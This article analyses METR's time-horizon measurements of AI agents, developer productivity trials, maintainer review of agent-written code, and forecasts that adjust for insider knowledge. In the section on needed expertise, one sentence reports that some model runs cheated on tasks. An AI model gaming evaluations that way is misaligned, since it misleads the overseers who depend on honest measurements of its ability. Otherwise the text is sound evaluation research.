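Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve is nearly flat. Tasks in this range vary in difficulty, but the longer ones are barely harder than the shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement for an agent than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

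One possible reason is that METR's baseliners spent time on short tasks reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for an agent.

The flat stretch mostly affects the horizons of older models. Six of the 26 models had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new curves changed these estimates substantially, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve. The finding therefore affects estimates of progress in the GPT-4 era but barely changes the recent trend.

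Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a unitless ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The labels greatly affect how impressive the progress looks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon nearly triples over that nine-point gain.

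The data Nguyen and Fithian used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, so the conversion from difficulty to minutes is unknown for longer tasks, and they see no reason why the line should continue. The curve could flatten again between, say, a week and a month, and a small gain in ability would then produce a huge jump in the horizon. It could also steepen, which would make real progress look like stagnation. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any horizon, because a check that assumes a straight line would miss both problems.

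### What a 50% success rate hides

An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks could have an even chance of solving each one. It could instead fail mainly at a few rare steps, as faul_sname suspected after racing Claude Code, and so always solve half of the tasks and never the rest.

These two explanations can produce exactly the same success rate at every length. Suppose that in one case every half-hour of work carries an 8% risk of failure, and in the other 8% of half-hours contain a step that the agent cannot do. A four-hour task then succeeds 51% of the time either way (0.92⁸). The difference appears only when researchers run the same task several times. If some steps are impossible for the agent, six runs of a task always give the same result. If the risk is spread evenly, they often don't:

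| Human time | Success rate in both cases | Tasks on which six runs all agree, if the risk is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 37% |
| 2 hours | 72% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 16% |

METR's data fall between the two cases. On about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, which would be rare if it had an even chance on each task. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The expected figure would be about 60% if human time determined the chance of success and the runs were independent.

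How much retrying helps depends on how GPT-5's failures are spread across tasks. If it had an even chance on every task near its horizon, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of them. But it always failed on about a third of these tasks, always succeeded on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, three attempts would produce at least one success on only about 63% of all these tasks.

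The same pattern makes agents more reliable, because an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to calculate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. That length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would need an 84% success rate on each run to have that 50% chance. For the invented agent used earlier to explain METR's curve, that would make the horizon about seven times shorter.

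### Half-lives and hazard rates

Several researchers have tried to work out from METR's curves how agents fail in the course of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which an agent has the same risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance halves over a fixed period:

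success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 39 minutes and its 99% horizon is under two minutes. A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a long chain of steps, each with the same small, independent chance of ending the attempt.

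Ord showed that this model could explain the data in METR's first paper. But it predicts an 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had found it to be four to six times shorter. Gus Hamilton then fitted a curve with one more parameter, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. The hazard is constant if this parameter is 1 and falls if it is lower. Zhao reports that Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

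Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate." With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.7, an agent would succeed on 32% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate. On tasks half as long as its horizon, it would succeed on 65% instead of 71%.

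Zhao shows that a falling hazard in METR's curves can't establish that an agent that survives the first hour of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next. Each task in the data has only one length, so the curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks and don't measure how the risk of failure changes during a single task.

An agent might have a half-life of eight hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and 30 minutes on the half that suit it badly, with a constant hazard in each group. Overall, it would succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 39% of three-hour tasks. So 42% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour, 23% of the remainder in the second, and only 13% of those left in the third. The risk appears to fall because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the group that suits the agent. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a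 footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao proves a more general result for the kind of curve METR fits. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. If the gap is smaller than fourfold, as it was for o3 and GPT-5 in METR's older data, only a rising hazard fits Zhao's model.

Repeated runs contain more information, so Zhao also analysed METR's individual runs. No version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the version 1.1 data, nine of ten leading models showed signs of a rising hazard, which would be expected if early mistakes caused later ones. But none of the ten showed these signs when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human lengths had been timed. Errors in the estimated lengths or the change in the mix of tasks might explain the difference.

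To learn how risk changes during a task, Zhao also has to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs on the short chains and 72% on the long ones. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps.

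At least about half of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. The experiment used only two small models and a kind of problem quite unlike METR's, but it shows that a longer task can be harder from the start. METR's data don't yet show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

If agents fail mainly at expert-only steps, which require knowledge an outsider would lack, it matters whether risk is spread over a task or concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an insider helps the agent that succeeds on 51% of four-hour tasks past one difficulty in each task. If the agent has an 8% risk of failing in every half-hour, removing the risk from one half-hour raises its success rate to only 56%. If instead 8% of half-hours contain a step it can't do, most of the tasks it fails contain just one such step, and help with that step raises its success rate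 to 87%. In the second case, a page of notes or five minutes of an insider's time might help more than a better model.

Repeated runs suggest that failures are concentrated in particular tasks, but they don't show why. An agent may fail six times out of six because it lacks specialist knowledge, because the task is harder throughout, or because the scoring is broken. To find out, someone would have to read the failed runs, or supply that knowledge and rerun the agent.

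### Where human time predicts less

Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness and found that agents did much worse on the messier, less structured ones. METR notes that its tasks are less messy than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success.

The relationship also varies between benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and measured how much the odds of failure rise when human time doubles. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.8 on METR's own tasks and by more on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR considers a horizon meaningless if the factor is below about 1.3 for most models.

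METR also found that some quantities that seem related to human time predict agents' results poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price, even though more expensive jobs ought to take longer. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble its own tasks, and Kwa still had no explanation in January 2026.

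The result is weak evidence against human time as a predictor of failure, because nobody timed the jobs. Human time could still predict failure well, since a job's price may be a poor measure of the hours it takes, as it is for hard bugs.

Video length is another poor substitute. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only when videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR then tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which it knew how much of the video was relevant, and found little or no relationship between the length of the relevant part and the model's success rate.

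METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of video doesn't require many more steps than one about a minute of video. People can also skip through a video, so its length isn't a good measure of human time. The explanation supports the idea that length predicts failure on software tasks because longer tasks usually contain more steps where something can go wrong.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, provides a better test. It estimates how long people take to do 108 jobs on a computer desktop. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records, old reports and emails, some of which arrive while it is working. The typical job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 21% of the jobs.

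Agents succeeded less often on jobs that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of jobs under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any job over 163 minutes. But short jobs were often hard too. The benchmark's threshold for a hard job is an average score below 30% of the available points across five models. Of the jobs that take people over two hours, 76% were hard for agents. Of those that take under half an hour, 44% were hard and only 11% were easy.

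Some of these short jobs require abilities that people use without effort. In one booking task, a person easily closes a pop-up window that moves around the screen. An agent that works from screenshots may fail the task however well it plans, because the button moves before it clicks.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also found that agents used more steps on jobs that take people longer. Human time therefore predicted how many steps an agent would use better than whether it would succeed. Today's models would probably score higher, but the contrast with software is too large to depend on the exact scores. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, at about 12 hours on software tasks.

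In the July 2025 study, METR estimated that the time horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It found that computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate to software horizons but were about two years behind. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling around every 20 months.

These computer-use figures are rough because METR had only the models' overall scores, not their results on individual tasks. To turn a score into a horizon, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software. The comparison therefore can't test whether human time predicts failure on computer-use tasks. If the true relationship is weaker, the gap could be quite different from 40- to 100-fold.

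Inaccurate mouse clicks were also an obstacle in the original OSWorld benchmark, which METR used. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. An agent that can't click accurately may fail a two-minute task and a two-hour task for the same reason. By mid-2026, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, but the typical task in the original takes a person only about two minutes.

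### Does needed expertise explain the exceptions?

If expert-only steps often stop agents, tasks that require unusual knowledge should be harder for them than other tasks of the same length. An analyst tested this and similar ideas in 2026 with task data and software from METR. For each task in HCAST and RE-Bench, the analyst compared the success rate that METR's curve predicts with the rate that four recent models achieved. The difference, or residual, is positive if a task is harder for agents than its length suggests.

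The analyst then had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and grade the task on about 25 properties, mostly by answering yes or no. These included whether an agent can check its own score with little effort, whether several people could divide up the work, and whether the task needs new ideas.

Two of the properties are close to needed expertise. One was whether the task resembles common training material or requires unusual skills or knowledge. The other was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it has already learned. Tasks that could be solved this way were slightly easier than their length predicts, but the result was barely significant on one of three measures, and with so many properties tested, it could easily be due to chance. No other property gave a significant result in the expected direction.

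On present evidence, the expertise a task requires doesn't explain the residuals, though the test was too weak to rule it out. GPT-5.4 graded whether each task needs expertise without seeing reference solutions, so it may have misjudged some tasks. Its yes-or-no grades also treat a task that needs one obscure fact the same as a task that needs years of specialist training. Runs in which a model cheated counted as failures, even if the model could have done the task honestly. METR's tasks are also fairly similar, because METR designed them to need little context.

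Another problem is that the human times depend on what the baseliner knew. If an insider set a task's length, an agent without the same knowledge would seem to do worse than that length predicts. A newcomer's time would include the time spent gaining that knowledge, so the agent's failure would look normal. A proper test would need times from both insiders and newcomers on the same tasks, and METR's trial on its own code produced only four such pairs.

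The analyst still thinks agents do best on tasks close to their training data, and on tasks where they can make small changes and watch a score improve. This is a guess based on reading transcripts, and the statistics neither confirmed nor contradicted it.

### Training on the suite's topics

If closeness to training data matters, AI companies could raise their models' horizons by training on the topics the test tasks cover. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this would be easy. During 2025, the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The paper that introduced HCAST describes what every task is about, and many of these 14 are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could write or buy practice tasks on those topics, and getting one or two more of the 14 right would noticeably lengthen its model's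 horizon.

In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. But its horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which seem to have been cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. There is no direct evidence for that, but the example shows how much one topic can affect a horizon when there are so few tasks.

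shash42 doesn't accuse any company of training for METR's chart. Companies have commercial reasons to improve at the same topics, so the effect could be unintentional. Training of this kind gives a model familiarity with certain types of problem, and some of it may carry over to other work. But the human times stay the same, so the horizon rises exactly as it would if the model's general software skill had improved. Nobody has estimated how much of the trend comes from this.

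METR has since enlarged the suite, so the figure of 14 tasks is out of date, but a larger suite on the same topics would have the same weakness. Kwa accepted much of the concern in the January note. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which could favour skills that are about to improve. Companies can also train models on any task that can be scored automatically. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, and Kwa thinks this would be hard.

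shash42 also suggested that the exponential trend might be a product of METR's logistic curve, and showed that overall accuracy on HCAST is enough to reproduce it. This objection is weaker. A METR researcher fitted a different curve to the same data and still found exponential growth, as did a reader who used a method that assumes no particular curve. According to the METR researcher, the trend appears because the lengths of the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' scores rise at a steady rate. Training on the suite's topics would also raise those scores, so a different curve can't answer the objection about topics. For that, METR would need to test models on software tasks from areas that companies have had no reason to train on.

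## Do benchmark results carry over to work that needs context and judgement?

In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced programmers working in their own repositories took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. According to METR's paper, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for years. They listed the bugs they meant to fix and the features they meant to add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers can't explain the result.

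METR (2026) noted in a follow-up that February that the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the developers were wrong even about its direction, since they expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still thought it had cut it by 20%. A programmer's own impression of how much an agent helps is therefore weak evidence.

Familiarity seems to have contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on tasks that developers said they already knew well. Some developers also complained that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. A maintainer who knows which line to change gains little from an agent that has to find it, and still has to check the agent's work.

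### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

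Both of the new intervals include zero. Some people online still reported the second row as a finding that AI makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR did not write this. METR called its own data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, and perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

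Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of its effect. Suppose AI cuts eight of a developer's tasks from 2 hours each to 1.8, and two others from 20 hours each to 2. Across all ten tasks, the work falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Running agents in parallel causes a different problem. A developer might start agents on two tasks, switch between them, and finish both in two hours. If the developer logs two hours for each task, the record shows no gain over doing each by hand in two hours, even though the developer has done twice as much. Some developers also failed to finish tasks for which METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly dropped the slow tasks, the average time without AI came out too low.

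METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that recent models are causing "material acceleration", though the more cautious wording fits the numbers better.

In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids most of these problems, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody chose their own task or had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

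That figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. It also comes from a single task that can be scored by timing, so it is a poor guide to work where people disagree about what counts as good.

Estimates from inside AI companies are larger but rest on more assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but when METR had people review code written by agents, much of it fell short of the projects' standards. A METR study from November 2026 also suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according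 to Newsroom America.

### Passing the tests is not enough

Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests to decide whether an agent has succeeded. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared such tests with human review on 18 tasks from two repositories in the first trial. Maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found that all of them needed more work before the projects could merge them into their main code.

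The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a solution. For the four solutions that had passed the tests, they estimated 26 minutes, a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task. These are rough guesses, because the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers and worked by comparing the agent's code with the human solution.

If repairing the agent's work on a 78-minute task takes 42 minutes, using the agent should nearly halve the time, yet the trial found a slowdown. Writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code could take up the time saved, or repairs may take longer than METR guessed. The trial's developers also worked alongside their tools, whereas this agent worked alone.

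The 38% success rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour, and METR took this as evidence that the core programming was no harder than in its own suite. But time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers, and the 1.3 hours is how long these tasks took insiders. Newcomers would probably have taken longer, so the agent may have done better than its horizon predicts. The sample of 18 tasks is too small to tell, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way.

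METR (2026) answered one objection to that comparison in March by recruiting actual maintainers. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

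The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR treats 68% as the highest score to expect. If the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Across all the issues, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their standard easier to meet.

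The gap between the maintainers' scores and the test scores may also have been growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that issues in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written task may not match the tests. An agent could then solve the problem as described and still fail. METR found little sign of this when maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of them.

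The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and today's agents would probably do better. The agents also had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code.

### Missing knowledge or careless work?

METR recorded what was wrong with the 15 solutions it reviewed in August 2025. It did not sort the defects by cause, so the last column is inferred from its descriptions.

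| Defect | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% | Either |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% | Carelessness |
| Documentation missing or below project standards | 89% | 75% | Either |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% | Carelessness |
| Verbose, brittle or hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% | Mostly carelessness |

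Every solution had at least three of these defects. An agent needs no inside knowledge to write tests for its own code or run a formatting tool, so it could have done much of the missing work. Documentation is harder to classify. Leaving it out altogether is careless, but an outsider may not know what a particular project expects it to contain.

In the March study, maintainers rejected some solutions because the code did not follow the repository's standards and others because it broke something elsewhere. Both faults suggest missing project knowledge, since a newcomer may not know the standards or which other parts depend on the code they are changing. But running the project's full test suite might have caught some of the breakages, so carelessness probably contributed to those.

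One of the August tasks shows how the two can mix. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The maintainer's version counted the characters with a function already in the project. The agent wrote its own helper instead, which added code to maintain. The agent also added type checks for each input, which the maintainer's version doesn't have. A regular contributor would probably have known about the existing function, but the agent could have found it by searching the repository.

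### Work that no test can score

In one judgement task in METR's update of 20 November 2026, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Newsroom America also says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Both statements can be true if a design can meet the bar without being one METR would run. METR's own wording is the better guide to progress because it compares models over time, and it implies a clear improvement within a year. But verdicts this coarse can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

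In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. LMCA contains over a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Researchers compare the scores that experts and a model give each argument.

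Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

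Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. By research taste, Todd means the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. But Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. In this benchmark, a model designs experiments to optimise an outcome, such as fine-tuning another model for a specific task, and its taste is rated higher if it needs less computing power to reach the same result. Those experiments have a measurable goal, however, and choosing a goal is a large part of what people usually mean by taste.

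Tests on real jobs are less favourable to AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's internal figures show that results can be uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

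OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training. So an agent may fail at most afternoon-long jobs of a particular kind even if it can complete some jobs that take days.

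In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal results indicated. The same comparison for Google gave a factor of 41.

Part of this difference could come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. If OpenAI's staff judged lengths by how long they would need, their times would be shorter than those of the contractors METR timed. But the largest gap between maintainers and contractors in METR's small trial was 19-fold, on a very short task, and the gap probably shrinks for longer work. Familiarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Naam's horizons are also converted from an index rather than measured directly, so the factor itself could be quite inaccurate.

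### Do agents lack context or judgement?

There are two main explanations for why agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. They may lack context that someone could give them, such as a project's conventions, its past failures and what its users need. Or they may lack judgement, and would make bad decisions even with that context.

If agents struggle because they lack context, an agent should do about as well as an able person who is equally new to the project. It should improve a lot once it gets notes, examples or a reviewer's comments, and it should have no special difficulty when the instructions contain everything relevant. If agents struggle because they lack judgement, notes should help little, agents should fall short even on self-contained work, and newer models should do better without any extra information.

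The August 2025 review is some evidence that the agent did not fail simply because it lacked context. METR read all the issues and believed none required private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. The agent had the repository and still produced nothing the projects could merge. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, did better on its internal issues, and three of their four solutions were good enough to merge. But those were different tasks, judged by different people, and a mature public project may have stricter standards.

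Differences between models also suggest that missing context isn't the whole explanation. In the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote cleaner code than Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, although all of them worked on the same issues in the same repositories. The models differed in how well they used the information they had. That could reflect judgement, or a habit of checking existing code before writing more, which a developer can encourage with instructions.

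METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality, and suggests giving agents good examples from the project. This is plausible for defects such as missing tests. A sentence in the instructions might prevent some of them, and it would be odd to call an agent's judgement poor because nobody had written that sentence.

The philosophical arguments are the best evidence that models lack judgement rather than context. An argument about decision theory is fully stated in the text, and a model that has read most published philosophy probably has the background to assess it. Even so, matching the experts' scores depends partly on knowing how strict those experts are, which a model could learn from a few scored examples.

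Results on evaluation design are harder to interpret. To propose something METR would use, a model needs information about which evaluations METR already has, what it has tried and what it has the resources to run. A talented researcher from another field might also fail without that information. The improvement over the past year suggests that the models' limited ability was a large part of the problem, unless METR also gave the newer models more background.

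A lack of judgement alone doesn't explain OpenAI's figures. Agents mostly succeed at checking on training runs, which seems to require at least some judgement. They usually fail at complex inference code tasks, even though the code either works or doesn't. This may be because they don't know enough about OpenAI's own systems, or because the programming is hard.

Missing context and careless work probably explain much of the gap in ordinary coding, while the self-contained arguments point to a real but shrinking shortfall in judgement. Researchers could test the role of context by giving agents the same issues with and without a page of notes from the maintainers, then having other maintainers review the results without knowing which agents had the notes. If missing context was the problem, the notes should raise the acceptance rate for solutions that pass the tests from roughly 34% towards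 the 68% that maintainers gave to human solutions, but if the rate barely changed, better notes would not close the gap.

Supplying context also takes an insider's time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial knew their projects well and could have typed anything relevant into the prompt, but their tasks still took longer with AI. Writing notes on a project's conventions is worth the time if agents will use them on hundreds of tasks, but explaining a five-minute fix to an agent may take a maintainer longer than making it.

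## How should forecasts allow for the gap between narrow expertise and general skill?

A forecaster who wants to know when agents will manage a month of an insider's work first has to convert that month into newcomer hours, because METR's time horizons are in newcomer hours. Let *H* be the current 50% horizon, *d* the doubling time, *L* the hours an insider needs for the target task and *c* the familiarity factor. A newcomer needs *cL* hours, so the horizon has to become *cL*/*H* times longer. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings, and each doubling takes *d* months:

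wait = *d* log₂(*cL*/*H*)

For example, with a horizon of 16 hours and a target of 167 hours (METR's figure for a working month), reaching the target takes about 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 12 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, if familiarity makes no difference (*c* = 1). A familiarity factor of 10 adds 3.3 doublings, or another 23 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one.

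METR's older suite could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. If we start from that figure instead and assume a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach tasks that take a newcomer a month in mid-2027 and, with *c* = 10, tasks that take an insider a month in mid-2028. Those dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, agents would reach 80% success seven to nine months later.

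Because of the logarithm, even large errors in *c* have a limited effect. The four ratios METR measured on its own code ran from about 6 to 19, and that whole range changes the wait by only six months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time matters more. With *c* = 10, the illustrative wait is 24 months at one pace and 47 at the other.

### If the familiarity factor changes

If *c* is the same for every task and constant over time, adjusting for familiarity only delays the forecast date. The horizon in insider hours might always be a tenth of the published one, for example, but both would double at the same pace.

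The factor could instead grow with the length of the task, because a longer project touches more of a system, including more undocumented parts. Suppose the factor doubles whenever a task becomes four times longer for an insider. The newcomer's time then grows eightfold, so the published horizon must double three times for the horizon in insider hours to double twice. A published doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.4 months when measured in insider hours.

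METR's trial on its own code suggests that unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time, since the contractors needed roughly the same extra time on every task. Eighty extra minutes on a month-long task (167 working hours) would delay the forecast by about a day. A newcomer to a large system would need far longer, and might spend a month learning it. But even that would only double the newcomer's time on a month-long task, which would delay the forecast by one doubling time.

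If the time needed to learn a system is fixed, progress also looks faster when measured in insider hours. Suppose learning the system takes 40 hours. A task that takes a newcomer 60 hours then takes an insider 20, and one that takes a newcomer 120 hours takes an insider 80. So when the published horizon doubles from 60 to 120 hours, the horizon in insider hours doubles twice. METR suspects an effect like this partly explains the 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified.

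The factor could also shrink over time. An agent that has read a project's old bug reports, change history and notes, or that keeps what it learns from one job to the next, is no longer a newcomer. If it knew everything the insider knows, it would face a 167-hour task instead of a 1,670-hour one. If the effective factor starts at 10 and halves every year, the horizon in insider hours doubles every 2.8 months. The extra growth from the shrinking factor ends once the agent knows as much as the insider.

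The table applies these assumptions to the illustrative case, with a horizon of 16 hours and a target of 167.

| Assumption about familiarity | Wait at a 7-month doubling time | Wait at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference | 24 months | 12 months |
| Newcomer needs one extra month | 31 months | 16 months |
| Factor of 10 now, halving every year | 30 months | 19 months |
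| Constant factor of 10 | 47 months | 24 months |
| Factor of 10 on an eight-hour task, doubling whenever length quadruples | 62 months | 32 months |

The fixed learning cost seems the best guess for ordinary features and changes. A growing factor is more plausible for faults in large private systems, where the search for the fault gets longer. Nobody has measured how quickly agents close the gap by learning at work, so the halving is only an example.

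### Steps that only an insider can do

On METR's curve, the success rate on any task approaches 100% as agents improve. That may be wrong for a project that depends on a fact no agent can find. Suppose one in ten weeks of insider work contains such a step. However capable agents became, they could finish at most 64% of month-long projects and about 6% of six-month projects on their own. Their 50% horizon would never exceed six and a half weeks of insider time.

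This limit applies only if nobody helps the agents. If an insider does five of the 167 hours and agents do the rest almost instantly, the project gets done about 33 times faster. Forecasts of when agents can work alone and forecasts of how much they speed people up can therefore differ by years.

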